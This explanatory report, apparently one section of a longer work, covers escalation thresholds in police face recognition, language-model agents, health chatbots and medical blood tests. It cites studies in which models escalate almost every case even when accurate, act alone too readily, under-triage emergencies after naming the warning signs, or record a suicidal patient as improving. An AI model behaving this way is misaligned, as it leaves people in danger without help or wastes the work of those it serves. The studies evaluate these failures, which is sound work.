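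The finding at 0.60 is weaker than it sounds. Mansfield counts a system as equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant, which is a weaker standard than an equivalence test. With the looser face settings, only seven people had a false match at 0.60. None was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walk-pasts. If ethnicity made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1.5%. All seven were also aged 21 to 30, an age group that made 26% of the walk-pasts. If age made no difference, the chance that all seven would be in the same one of the four age groups would be about one in 4,000. Luck is a poor explanation for the age pattern, even though odd patterns are easy to find after the fact.

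At a threshold of 0.60, the software detected Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time. This difference also counted as equitable because its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, even though its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 14 percentage points.

Only the age difference in detection was statistically significant, and it may have had little to do with faces. The software detected 84% of the volunteers under 21 and 90% of the rest. But most of the youngest volunteers were cadets who came on the busiest day, when the crowd could hide shorter people from the cameras. On that day, the software detected 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones. A tester who compared only age groups might have attributed the difference to the matching software instead of the camera's view.

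### The Police National Database

Police also search for suspects after a crime by comparing a photo, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator looks at the possible matches, and an investigating officer then reviews any the operator confirms.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software behind these searches, using photos of 401 of the volunteers from 2022 and a database of about 180,000 custody photos. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no cut-off, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it also suggests somebody when the right person isn't in the database.

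| Threshold | Detection: Asian | Detection: Black | Detection: white | False positives: Asian | False positives: Black | False positives: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

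At 0.80, the three groups have nearly the same detection rate but very different false positive rates. At 0.90, there are no false positives, but the detection rate for Black subjects is 11 points lower than for Asian subjects and four points lower than for white subjects. Both differences are statistically significant. Which threshold looks fairer therefore depends on whether a test measures false positives or detection.

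The figures for ethnicity also combine men and women, whose false positive rates differed greatly. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

A higher cut-off narrows the gap in percentage points but widens it as a ratio. At 0.70, the false positive rate for Black subjects is 39 points above the rate for white subjects, or about four times as high. At 0.80, it is about five points higher, but nearly 140 times as high. That ratio is very uncertain because the white rate's standard error is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that all the false positives came from one person. The difference in points is a better guide to how many extra people a search will wrongly return.

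Separate cut-offs for each ethnic group would face legal limits, and here they wouldn't equalise both the detection rate and the false positive rate. At 0.80, the software detects 98.7% of white subjects with a false positive rate of 0.04%. To get the false positive rate for Black subjects that low, the cut-off would have to be above 0.85, and at 0.85 the software detects only 96.8% of them. The software is worse at telling Black faces apart in these photos, so changing the cut-off can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

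False positives in these searches mainly affect people whose custody photos are in the database, because they may become suspects. NPL estimated who would be wrongly suggested if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. Black people account for 9.6% of the arrests in its calculation, but they would make up about 25% of the people wrongly suggested as the best match at a cut-off of 0.70.

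These rates don't measure how often searches of the real database give false matches. The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, so it has far more people to confuse with the suspect. But CCTV images are often worse than the volunteers' photos, which may lower the scores. The National Physical Laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the cut-off for image quality.

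### Raising the cut-off and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test in December 2025. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports, based on National Police Chiefs' Council documents, that the council then raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

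The share of searches that gave a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, so the number with a possible match fell from about 14,000 a month to 3,500. The council's documents say the higher cut-off reduced bias by race, age and sex but also had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The figures of 56% and 14% don't show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. In the NPL test, raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the detection rate only from 99.0% to 91.9%. The much larger fall in real searches could mean that most of the lost leads were false. It could also mean that true matches score lower on grainy CCTV images than on good photos, in which case police lost many real suspects. Officers could find out through below-the-line testing, by following up a random sample of the matches that scored between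 the two cut-offs.

Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the council refused to say which cut-off police now use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software finds a match in over 99% of searches if the right person is in the database. In the NPL test, the software reached a rate of 99.0% at a cut-off of 0.80 and higher rates at lower cut-offs. If the Home Office's figure comes from the same results, the operational cut-off is probably no higher than 0.80, and the false positive rates could be well above 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

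The Home Office replied to Wilding and Boffey that it took the findings seriously, that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", and that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the replacement, made by Idemia, on the same volunteers.

The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the data protection regulator about this, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

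His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces, examined the searches in a 2026 report. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* gives a slightly different timeline from the inspection, in which the council told chief constables about the higher cut-off in November 2024 and lowered it later that month.

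The inspection also casts doubt on the human review that is supposed to catch false matches. Investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. About a third of officers either wrongly believed that a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence or weren't sure whether it does. The inspectorate, HMICFRS, adds in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a match.

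The inspectors could not be certain whether the bias had led to any wrongful arrests. Many forces kept poor records of how they used the searches, so this doesn't show that there were none. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objects that police still use the software at settings more likely to misidentify women, Asian people and Black people.

### A cut-off from another company's software

Essex Police used live face recognition software from Corsight. In its impact assessment, the force said it would set the cut-off "at 0.6 or above" to get similar false positive rates across groups. But Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the NPL test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

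A threshold value means little outside the software it was set for. Mansfield also searched for still photos of the volunteers with NEC's software. Leaving aside a pair of identical twins, only ten false comparisons scored above 0.60 in nearly 4,000 searches. When NPL ran a similar test with Cognitec's software, about a third of the searches gave a false match at 0.70, even though that looks like a stricter threshold.

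The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused the 2022 street video, with 401 volunteers and a watchlist of about 180,000. It tested cut-offs from 35 to 70, and Essex Police ran the software at 55.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alerts | People with a false alert | False positives: Asian | False positives: Black | False positives: white |
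|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 | 0% | 0.18% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0% |
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% |

The differences in false positives were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below, but not at 55. At 55, there were seven false alerts, from one Asian man, one Black man and one Black woman. The rates for each group imply that the woman accounted for five. She walked past about ten times, so the software mistook her for someone else on about half of her walks. As with the shop's repeat customers, thousands of walk-pasts therefore provide much less evidence than thousands of different people would.

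NPL considers the software equitable at a threshold of 55. It also cites guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police, that the false positive rate should be below one in 1,000 in most deployments, which works much like an error limit. With a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated rate for Black women at 55 is about one in 1,200, just within the limit. But this estimate comes entirely from one of the 60 Black women in the test, so the true rate could easily be over the limit. Under the standard the shop applies to its refunds, the result for Black women would be "not enough data".

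The length of the watchlist can also change whether NPL considers the software equitable. At a cut-off of 50, the estimated rate for Black women is 0.27% with a watchlist of 18,000 and 0.027% with one of 1,800. NPL calls the software inequitable in the first case and equitable in the second, although the software, cut-off and faces are the same. Police who lengthen their watchlist therefore need to check whether the cut-off is still acceptable.

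### Why two tests of Corsight's software disagreed

In March 2026, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) revealed that Essex had paused its deployments because of possible accuracy and bias risks. Essex told Biometric Update that it had commissioned two academic studies, and that the first found a possible bias in the rate of correct identifications while the second found no statistically relevant bias. The force did not name the studies, but the University of Cambridge's work for Essex and the NPL test differ in much the same way.

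The Cambridge research ran from January to June 2025 and included a trial in which Essex Police used paid actors. At a cut-off of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, compared with 89.3% in the NPL test. It was more likely to identify men than women, and more likely to identify Black participants than those from other ethnic groups. False identifications were extremely rare.

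| | NPL test | Essex trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Extras and police cadets | Paid actors |
| Material | Saved video from London and Cardiff in 2022 | A trial by Essex Police in 2025 |
| Detection rate at 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| Differences in detection between groups | Not statistically significant | Higher for men and Black participants |

The two tests' results are more similar than the headlines suggest. NPL also found higher detection rates for men (90.3%) than for women (88.4%), and for Black volunteers (90.8%) than for white ones (87.6%). The 95% interval for the difference between Black and white volunteers runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points, so the NPL data are compatible with a detection rate that is really higher for Black volunteers. At a cut-off of 40, the difference between ethnic groups in the NPL data was statistically significant.

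Some of the apparent difference between ethnic groups in NPL's data may be due to location. More Black volunteers came to the deployment at Piccadilly Circus than to the others, and the software had its highest detection rate there, 93%.

The gap in overall detection is harder to explain. The NPL volunteers also walked through real crowds, so the gap isn't simply a difference between laboratory and street conditions. NPL had some advantages, though. It photographed the volunteers for the watchlist on the day they walked past, in good light and without glasses, while a real watchlist may contain older or worse photos. It also told them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Cameras, lighting and software versions may have differed too. Essex says it worked with the supplier to review the results and seek a software update, so NPL may have tested a newer version.

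A low detection rate also leaves more room for groups to differ. If a system detects nine in ten people overall, no group can do more than about ten points better than average, but if it detects only half, some groups can do much better than others. Testing under easy conditions can therefore hide differences that appear with worse images.

Essex Police had earlier reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts. A system could miss half the people it is meant to detect and still have that record, because a missed person produces no alert. Essex Police says it has now revised its policies and procedures and is confident it can start using the software again.

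## Do language models escalate at the right point as the stakes rise?

Language models don't reliably escalate at the right point as the stakes rise. When models decide for themselves whether to act or ask, they differ greatly in when they ask. Telling a model that mistakes have serious consequences helps most if it also reasons before answering. In tests on medical cases, models often mention a danger and then recommend less urgent care than it calls for. How often this happens depends heavily on which emergencies the test includes, and most tests include very few.

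### Who applies the threshold

The shop's system sets the threshold in ordinary code outside the model. The shop can change it from 0.90 to 0.98 in a minute and use stored scores to see which of last month's refunds would have gone to staff instead.

Suppose the shop instead gives a language model one tool that pays refunds and another that asks a member of staff, and tells it to use its judgement. The model will escalate some refunds and pay others, so it has a threshold of a sort, but nobody chose it or wrote it down. The shop can only estimate it by watching what the model does with refunds of known difficulty. To move it, the shop has to change the instructions or retrain the model, then measure again. (It can also block the model from paying large refunds at all, whatever the model would have chosen.)

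### Measuring an implicit threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the implicit thresholds of eight models from four families. Their four main datasets record real decisions: whether hotel guests cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person rated higher.

Each scenario included the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on similar cases. In a loan scenario, the model might read that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model first predicted the outcome, then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers compared scenarios with different stated accuracies to see how quickly each model stopped escalating as its chance of being right rose. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line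 crossed 50% as its threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The last column applies the cost rule in reverse to show how many times more a mistake would have to cost than a review for each model's threshold to be right. The shop's ratio is 10 for low-risk refunds, so GPT-5-nano's threshold would be about right for those. For medium-risk refunds the ratio is 50, and all six models with a threshold below 100% would act alone too readily. The other two would escalate more than half of all cases even if they were certain to be right, which would waste a lot of staff time on £15 refunds.

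Neither size nor family predicts the threshold. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini come from the same company, but their thresholds differ by 38 points, and the smaller model is more cautious. The thresholds are also less sharp than they look in the table. A cut-off in code would escalate every case below it and none above, whereas these models escalate more or less often as accuracy changes, and for some models the rate goes up and down instead of moving steadily in one direction. GPT-5-nano would therefore still act alone on some cases well below 91%.

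The researchers then withheld the accuracy statement, so each model had only its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this estimate by finding the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. These self-estimates averaged between 76% and 97% depending on the model, while true accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Models were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

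GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy, 80%, was nearly correct, but its estimates for individual conditions were off by −38 to +27 points. With a threshold of 53%, errors this large can reverse its decisions. Where it underestimates itself by 38 points, it would tend to escalate predictions that are right 85% of the time, because it would put their accuracy at only 47%. It would also tend to act on predictions that are right at most half the time in conditions where it overestimates itself by 27 points.

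A model's caution is also largely independent of its confidence. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy highest but still escalated most cases. Escalation rate alone doesn't show whether a model has low confidence in its accuracy or a low tolerance for risk, and the two problems need different corrections.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

To see whether a model would adjust to higher stakes, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when it is less than 75% confident that its action would be right. They counted how often each model made the better choice by that measure, with and without extended reasoning.

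| What the model had besides the accuracy statement | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The cost of a mistake | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The cost statement barely helped Qwen3.5-9B until the model could also reason at length. Reasoning alone didn't help, because the model predicted better but also escalated less. GPT-5-mini used the cost statement even at its lowest reasoning setting, which still allows some reasoning. With both the cost statement and reasoning, it still made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

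These results cover only one cost ratio, so they don't show whether the models would become even stricter, as the shop would need, if a mistake cost 50 or 1,000 times as much as a review.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the stated accuracy, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and escalating if the result is above 1. The trained model made the right choice almost every time at ratios from 2 to 50, even for film recommendations, which were not in its training examples.

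However, the model depended on the accuracy statement. Without one, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. It still made the right choice about 84% of the time, because any figure in that range leads to the same choice at extreme cost ratios. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The shop would therefore have to tell such a model how accurate it is, and the right figure differs by segment. In the shop's test, the system was right on 98.6% of all automated refunds but only 97.5% of medium-risk ones, which have a threshold of 98%. A model given the overall figure would pay medium-risk refunds without asking, but would send them to staff if given the segment's own figure.

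Models may be cautious about some subjects regardless of their accuracy. On an additional dataset of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, six models escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, and withholding the accuracy statement changed little. Low accuracy explains part of this, since the models predicted people's choices correctly only 61% to 70% of the time even with the statement. But Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68% of the dilemmas even though its 61% accuracy was above its threshold of about 56% on other tasks.

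### A health chatbot at four levels of urgency

A health chatbot usually has no colleague to ask, so it escalates by telling the user to see a doctor or go to an emergency department. Doctors use "under-triage" for a recommendation that is less urgent than it should be, and "over-triage" for one that is more urgent than necessary. These correspond to missed and needless escalations.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Half of the descriptions had one clearly correct level of urgency.

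| Correct advice | Descriptions | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health was right about 66% of the time across all four urgency levels, but its accuracy at each level differed considerably from that average. It missed 33 of the 64 emergencies, each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. For the least urgent cases, it gave unnecessarily urgent advice in 83 of 128 responses, though it never sent those patients to an emergency department.

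The emergency figure comes from only two illnesses, each described with and without test results. The system under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32. Sixteen versions of one description provide far less evidence than 16 different patients, as with the repeat customers in the shop's data.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery). The system recognised the emergency in all 128 responses. Adding these responses to the total would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how many real emergencies the system misses, because the cases were not a random sample of real emergencies. The results do suggest that the danger lies in less obvious emergencies. In the asthma case, the system described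 rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of trouble but then discounted it, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

Test results such as blood pressure and laboratory values helped mainly with harmless cases. They raised the share of correct advice from 5% to 66% for people who could stay at home. The miss rate for emergencies was 47% without test results and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

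The study found under-triage in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, a difference that was not significant. The data are compatible with differences from about −8 to +14 percentage points, so this is another case of "not enough data" by the shop's standard.

Some of the errors may come from the test's format. The prompt made ChatGPT Health choose one of four levels, while in an ordinary conversation it could have hedged or asked for more details. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes this objection in its title. The title of an earlier version attributed the failure to the format instead of the model. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a newer test of health chatbots, allows the chatbot to ask questions. If a user writes only that she feels dizzy, the chatbot is expected to ask for the missing information and give brief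 safety advice.

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a smaller comparison, reported better results. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department. The online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health advice service, missed one, a sudden form of glaucoma, for which it recommended a call with a nurse. With only five cases, a chatbot could get every one right and still have a true miss rate as high as 45%.

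### Psychiatric emergencies

A much broader test, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer missed emergencies. It used 112 invented psychiatric cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, a psychiatrist checked them, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into messages from a patient or relative. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 15.9%. The interval is wide because it accounts for the same few cases being reused across chatbots.

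Needless urgency was much more common, accounting for 763 of the 786 wrong answers across all levels. The other 23 were not urgent enough. That equals the number of missed emergencies, so every case of under-triage was at the most severe level. An average over the four levels would make the chatbots look cautious and hide that all their dangerous mistakes were in one segment.

In all 23, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, just as ChatGPT Health did with asthma. In their explanations, the chatbots often described a severe decline but treated it as less than an emergency because the patient had no active suicidal intent or had not been violent. In both studies, many of the misses came after the system had mentioned the warning signs, so a tester who checks only whether a chatbot mentions the danger would count these answers as successes.

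A cut-off on stated confidence would not have caught the errors, because the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96% of all answers, including all 23 misses.

The test was easier than real life in some ways, because the prompt told the chatbots that the task was psychiatric triage, and the messages, typically over 500 words long, contained every relevant fact. Some of the correct answers were debatable, since pairs of clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. When Weilnhammer and colleagues counted only the cases that at least 75% of clinicians called emergencies, the miss rate was 8.1%.

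A safeguard can also respond to the wrong features of a message. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested when ChatGPT Health shows a banner with a crisis helpline. For a man who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal laboratory results. It appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. It was less reliable when the patient had a method in mind than when he had none, even though having a method in mind signals greater risk.

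### Screening for self-harm

Another approach is to ask a model the same question many times and escalate if its answers conflict. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built such a system with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It labels a text safe, unsafe or uncertain and keeps sampling until one label is clearly ahead. If no label gets clearly ahead, the text goes to a second reviewer and then a third, both also Claude, and finally to a person.

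On 161 chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm, the false alarm rate fell from 15.9% with a single question to 9.5% with repeated sampling. Karnam and Joshi call this a 40% reduction, but the rates correspond to about seven false alarms in 44 safe texts and four in 42, so the drop could easily be luck. The share of unsafe texts that the system called safe stayed at 28.3%. They attribute many of these misses to bad labels, such as appropriate refusals that annotators had marked as unsafe.

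The study also used 250 Reddit posts, 50 of them from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts. With too few samples, the system never reached a decision and escalated everything. Every version that did reach decisions missed the same five of the 50 forum posts. Two were by writers who denied suicidal intent, one was by someone worried about another person, and two expressed distress indirectly.

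Repeated sampling can't correct these mistakes. It shows which answer the model gives most often, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will look certain. Even at the recommended setting, under 4% of the chatbot responses and under 1% of the Reddit posts were sent to a person. Neither dataset records how severe the risk was, so the results can't show whether the misses were among the most dangerous cases.

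VERA-MH, developed by the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users at different levels of suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the test's automatic scoring with the judgement of the company's own clinicians. The study simulated 90 conversations between artificial users at four levels of risk and three chatbots: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation.

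Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among clinicians and 0.81 between the clinicians' consensus and an automatic judge based on GPT-4o. Agreement was stronger when the user was at imminent risk, though the subgroups were small. Automatic scoring still missed roughly one in five instances of behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, catching between 77% and 85% depending on the model that did the judging.

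The simulated users also didn't always match their assigned segment. Clinicians rated the user's risk at the intended level 72% of the time, and when they didn't, they nearly always rated it lower. A tester who sorted the conversations by intended level would therefore put some milder cases in the severe segments.

The judge found that the chatbots failed to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in half of the 90 conversations. In ten conversations where the risk was immediate, they failed to stress emergency help or to address what might keep the user from seeking it. Those ten are 11% of all the conversations, but most of the 90 involved no immediate risk. Clinicians chose "imminent" in 18% of their risk ratings, which would be about 16 conversations. If the judge identified roughly the same conversations as immediate risks, the chatbots failed in this way in over half of them.

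Developers' own figures give less detail. Bentley and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicidal plan or intent to ChatGPT. This figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT handles the situation badly, but a 1% error rate would affect about 12,000 people a week. The British bank NatWest has a chatbot for fraud victims that hands over to another channel if, for example, a customer seems vulnerable. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that the chatbot catches over 90% of the cases that need a hand-off, and that over 90% of its hand-offs are appropriate. They don't give the number of cases or separate figures for vulnerable customers.

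### Agents that should call a clinician

Small models did much worse in a test where the right action depended on changing information. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 scenarios, such as a nurse-line call about chest pain, and turned them into 400 synthetic episodes. In some episodes, a fact was missing, two sources conflicted, or a warning sign arrived after the request. The model could answer, ask a question, decline or escalate.

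The main test had 320 episodes, of which 100 required escalation. The researchers tried a plain prompt and one that included a checklist of possible problems and warned that missed escalations are worse than needless ones. Finally, they added keyword rules that could override the model's choice.

| Model | Missed: plain prompt | Missed: checklist | Needless: checklist | Missed: keyword rules | Needless: keyword rules |
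|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98% | 97% | 0% | 16% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 90% | 0% | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 46% | 2% | 16% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 48% | 1% | 12% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 32% | 2% | 24% | 7% |

Without the keyword rules, the models almost never escalated needlessly, but they missed between a third and nearly all of the cases that needed a person. In the psychiatric test, by contrast, the chatbots erred towards urgency. Gemma-3-4B did worse with the checklist because it began asking questions in cases it had previously escalated. Llama-3.2-3B asked a question in 70% of the episodes that called for escalation. Asking can delay help for a patient with chest pain, even though it seems cautious.

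Stated confidence was again of little use because it was nearly the same for right and wrong decisions, averaging between 0.83 and 0.95. When Zheng and colleagues tuned a confidence cut-off on separate episodes, the best one left every decision unchanged. In one episode, a patient disclosed active suicidal thoughts after an appointment, and Qwen3-1.7B still drafted a note recording an improvement and stated a confidence of 0.90.

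The keyword rules sharply reduced missed escalations, but they were fragile. In a follow-up check, they matched all 30 phrases but none of the 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". One rule, meant to detect a numb arm, also matched the words "pharmacy, lot number".

One of the researchers decided the right action for every episode, and no clinician checked the answers. The test also sorts episodes by what is wrong with the information, not by how ill the patient is, so it can't show whether misses become more common as the danger grows.

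### Older and newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the commercial models in these tests, and Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that ChatGPT Health may also change with updates. Newer models don't necessarily escalate better. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in each of four families. From the older model to the newer one, the share of emergencies recognised rose by 7.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4.2 points for Grok, stayed the same for GPT-5, and fell by 3.6 points for Gemini Pro. But Gemini Pro's accuracy across all levels rose by 25 points, so a model can improve greatly overall without improving on emergencies, the segment where mistakes are most dangerous.

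However, each chatbot was tested on at most 28 emergencies, so a difference of 3.6 points is a single case. Even a chatbot that recognised all 28 could have a true miss rate as high as 10%. A 2% limit requires 149 cases without a miss.

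## Have separate thresholds given better results in medicine?

Separate thresholds have given mixed results in medicine. In one study, a looser cut-off for low-risk patients avoided hundreds of lung scans, and no patient who skipped a scan had a clot in the next three months. In a large trial, separate cut-offs for women and men identified many more women with heart damage, but the women's health didn't clearly improve. In a study of autism screening, separate cut-offs would have found more girls but fewer boys, though that result depends on how complete the recorded diagnoses are.

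Medicine offers useful evidence because doctors in the first two studies used the new cut-offs on real patients, and researchers followed those patients afterwards. The tests of police face recognition and health chatbots ended with the alert or the advice, so they couldn't show what happened to anyone next. The blood tests are also much like an escalation threshold on a risk score, because a high result leads to a closer look.

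### Fewer scans for suspected lung clots

A blood clot in the lungs, or pulmonary embolism, can kill, but its symptoms have many other causes. A CT scan can find the clot, but it takes time and exposes the patient to radiation, so doctors often first measure D-dimer, a fragment that dissolving clots leave in the blood. According to The Bottom Line's *PEG-eD*, an appraisal of the study described below, most hospitals skipped the scan only for low-risk patients with a D-dimer under 500 nanograms per millilitre. They usually sent moderate-risk patients straight to a scan.

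In *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism with d-Dimer Adjusted to Clinical Probability*, Kearon, de Wit and colleagues (2019) tested a looser rule on 2,017 Canadian outpatients. In this study, known as PEGeD, doctors first rated each patient's risk with the Wells score, a seven-item checklist. Low-risk patients skipped the scan if their D-dimer was under 1,000, and moderate-risk patients skipped it if theirs was under 500. High-risk patients always had a scan. The researchers excluded anyone whose D-dimer result was available before the risk rating, so the result couldn't influence the rating.

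| Patients who skipped the scan | Number | Clots within three months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, D-dimer under 500 | 970 | 0 | 0% to 0.39% |
| Low risk, D-dimer 500 to 999 | 315 | 0 | 0% to 1.20% |
| Moderate risk, D-dimer under 500 | 40 | 0 | 0% to 8.8% |
| All | 1,325 | 0 | 0% to 0.29% |

Kearon and colleagues report the intervals for the 315 and for all 1,325. Both match Wilson's formula, which also gives the other two.

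The figure for all 1,325 patients is the most impressive but the least relevant, because the usual rule would also have spared most of them a scan. The 315 patients in the second row are the real test of the higher cut-off. The researchers planned the study to rule out a clot rate of 2%, the same as the shop's error limit, and this group's rate is within that limit. The 40 moderate-risk patients are too few to support a conclusion, as The Bottom Line also notes.

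Under the new rule, 34.3% of patients had a scan, compared with 51.9% under the usual one, a difference of about 355 scans. The higher cut-off for low-risk patients accounts for 315 of these, and letting moderate-risk patients use the blood test accounts for the other 40.

The study had no comparison group. The researchers counted only clots that caused symptoms, which may be the right measure for patients, but they would have missed a small clot that dissolved unnoticed. Thirty-four patients died during the three months, but the researchers attributed none of the deaths to a lung clot. The only untreated patient who later had a clot had a D-dimer of 1,200 and a scan that had found nothing, so the cut-off was not the cause.

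A later check of the PEGeD rule was less reassuring. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism*, a review of the trials, describes how the rule would have performed in another 3,302 patients. It would have spared 1,621 of them a scan, and 38 of those (2.3%, interval 1.7% to 3.2%) had a clot. Thirty-six of the 38 were among the 414 patients whose D-dimer was under 1,000 but above an alternative cut-off that depends on age. The clot rate was 8.7% in that group and under 0.2% in the other 1,207 patients.

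PEGeD found no clots in a similar group, its 315 low-risk patients with a D-dimer between 500 and 999. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Part of it may come from how the studies counted clots, because the later check included clots that doctors found at the first examination, while nobody in PEGeD looked for clots in the patients who skipped the scan. The patients may also have differed, since only 7.4% of PEGeD's patients had a clot at the start, a lower share than in two earlier studies of adjusted cut-offs, according to The Bottom Line.

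The rule is also less certain for people who have had a clot before. *The diagnostic performance of the YEARS and Pulmonary Embolism Graduated D-dimer algorithms* applied it to 188 such patients, roughly 30% of whom had a new clot. The rule would have spared 80 of them a scan. Two of those 80 had a clot (2.5%, confidence interval 0.7% to 8.7%), and both were low-risk patients with a D-dimer under 1,000.

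PEGeD is still good evidence that a separate cut-off can avoid many scans without harming patients like those in the study. A hospital that wants to copy it should look separately at its own patients whose results fall between the old cut-off and the new one.

### Heart damage in women and men

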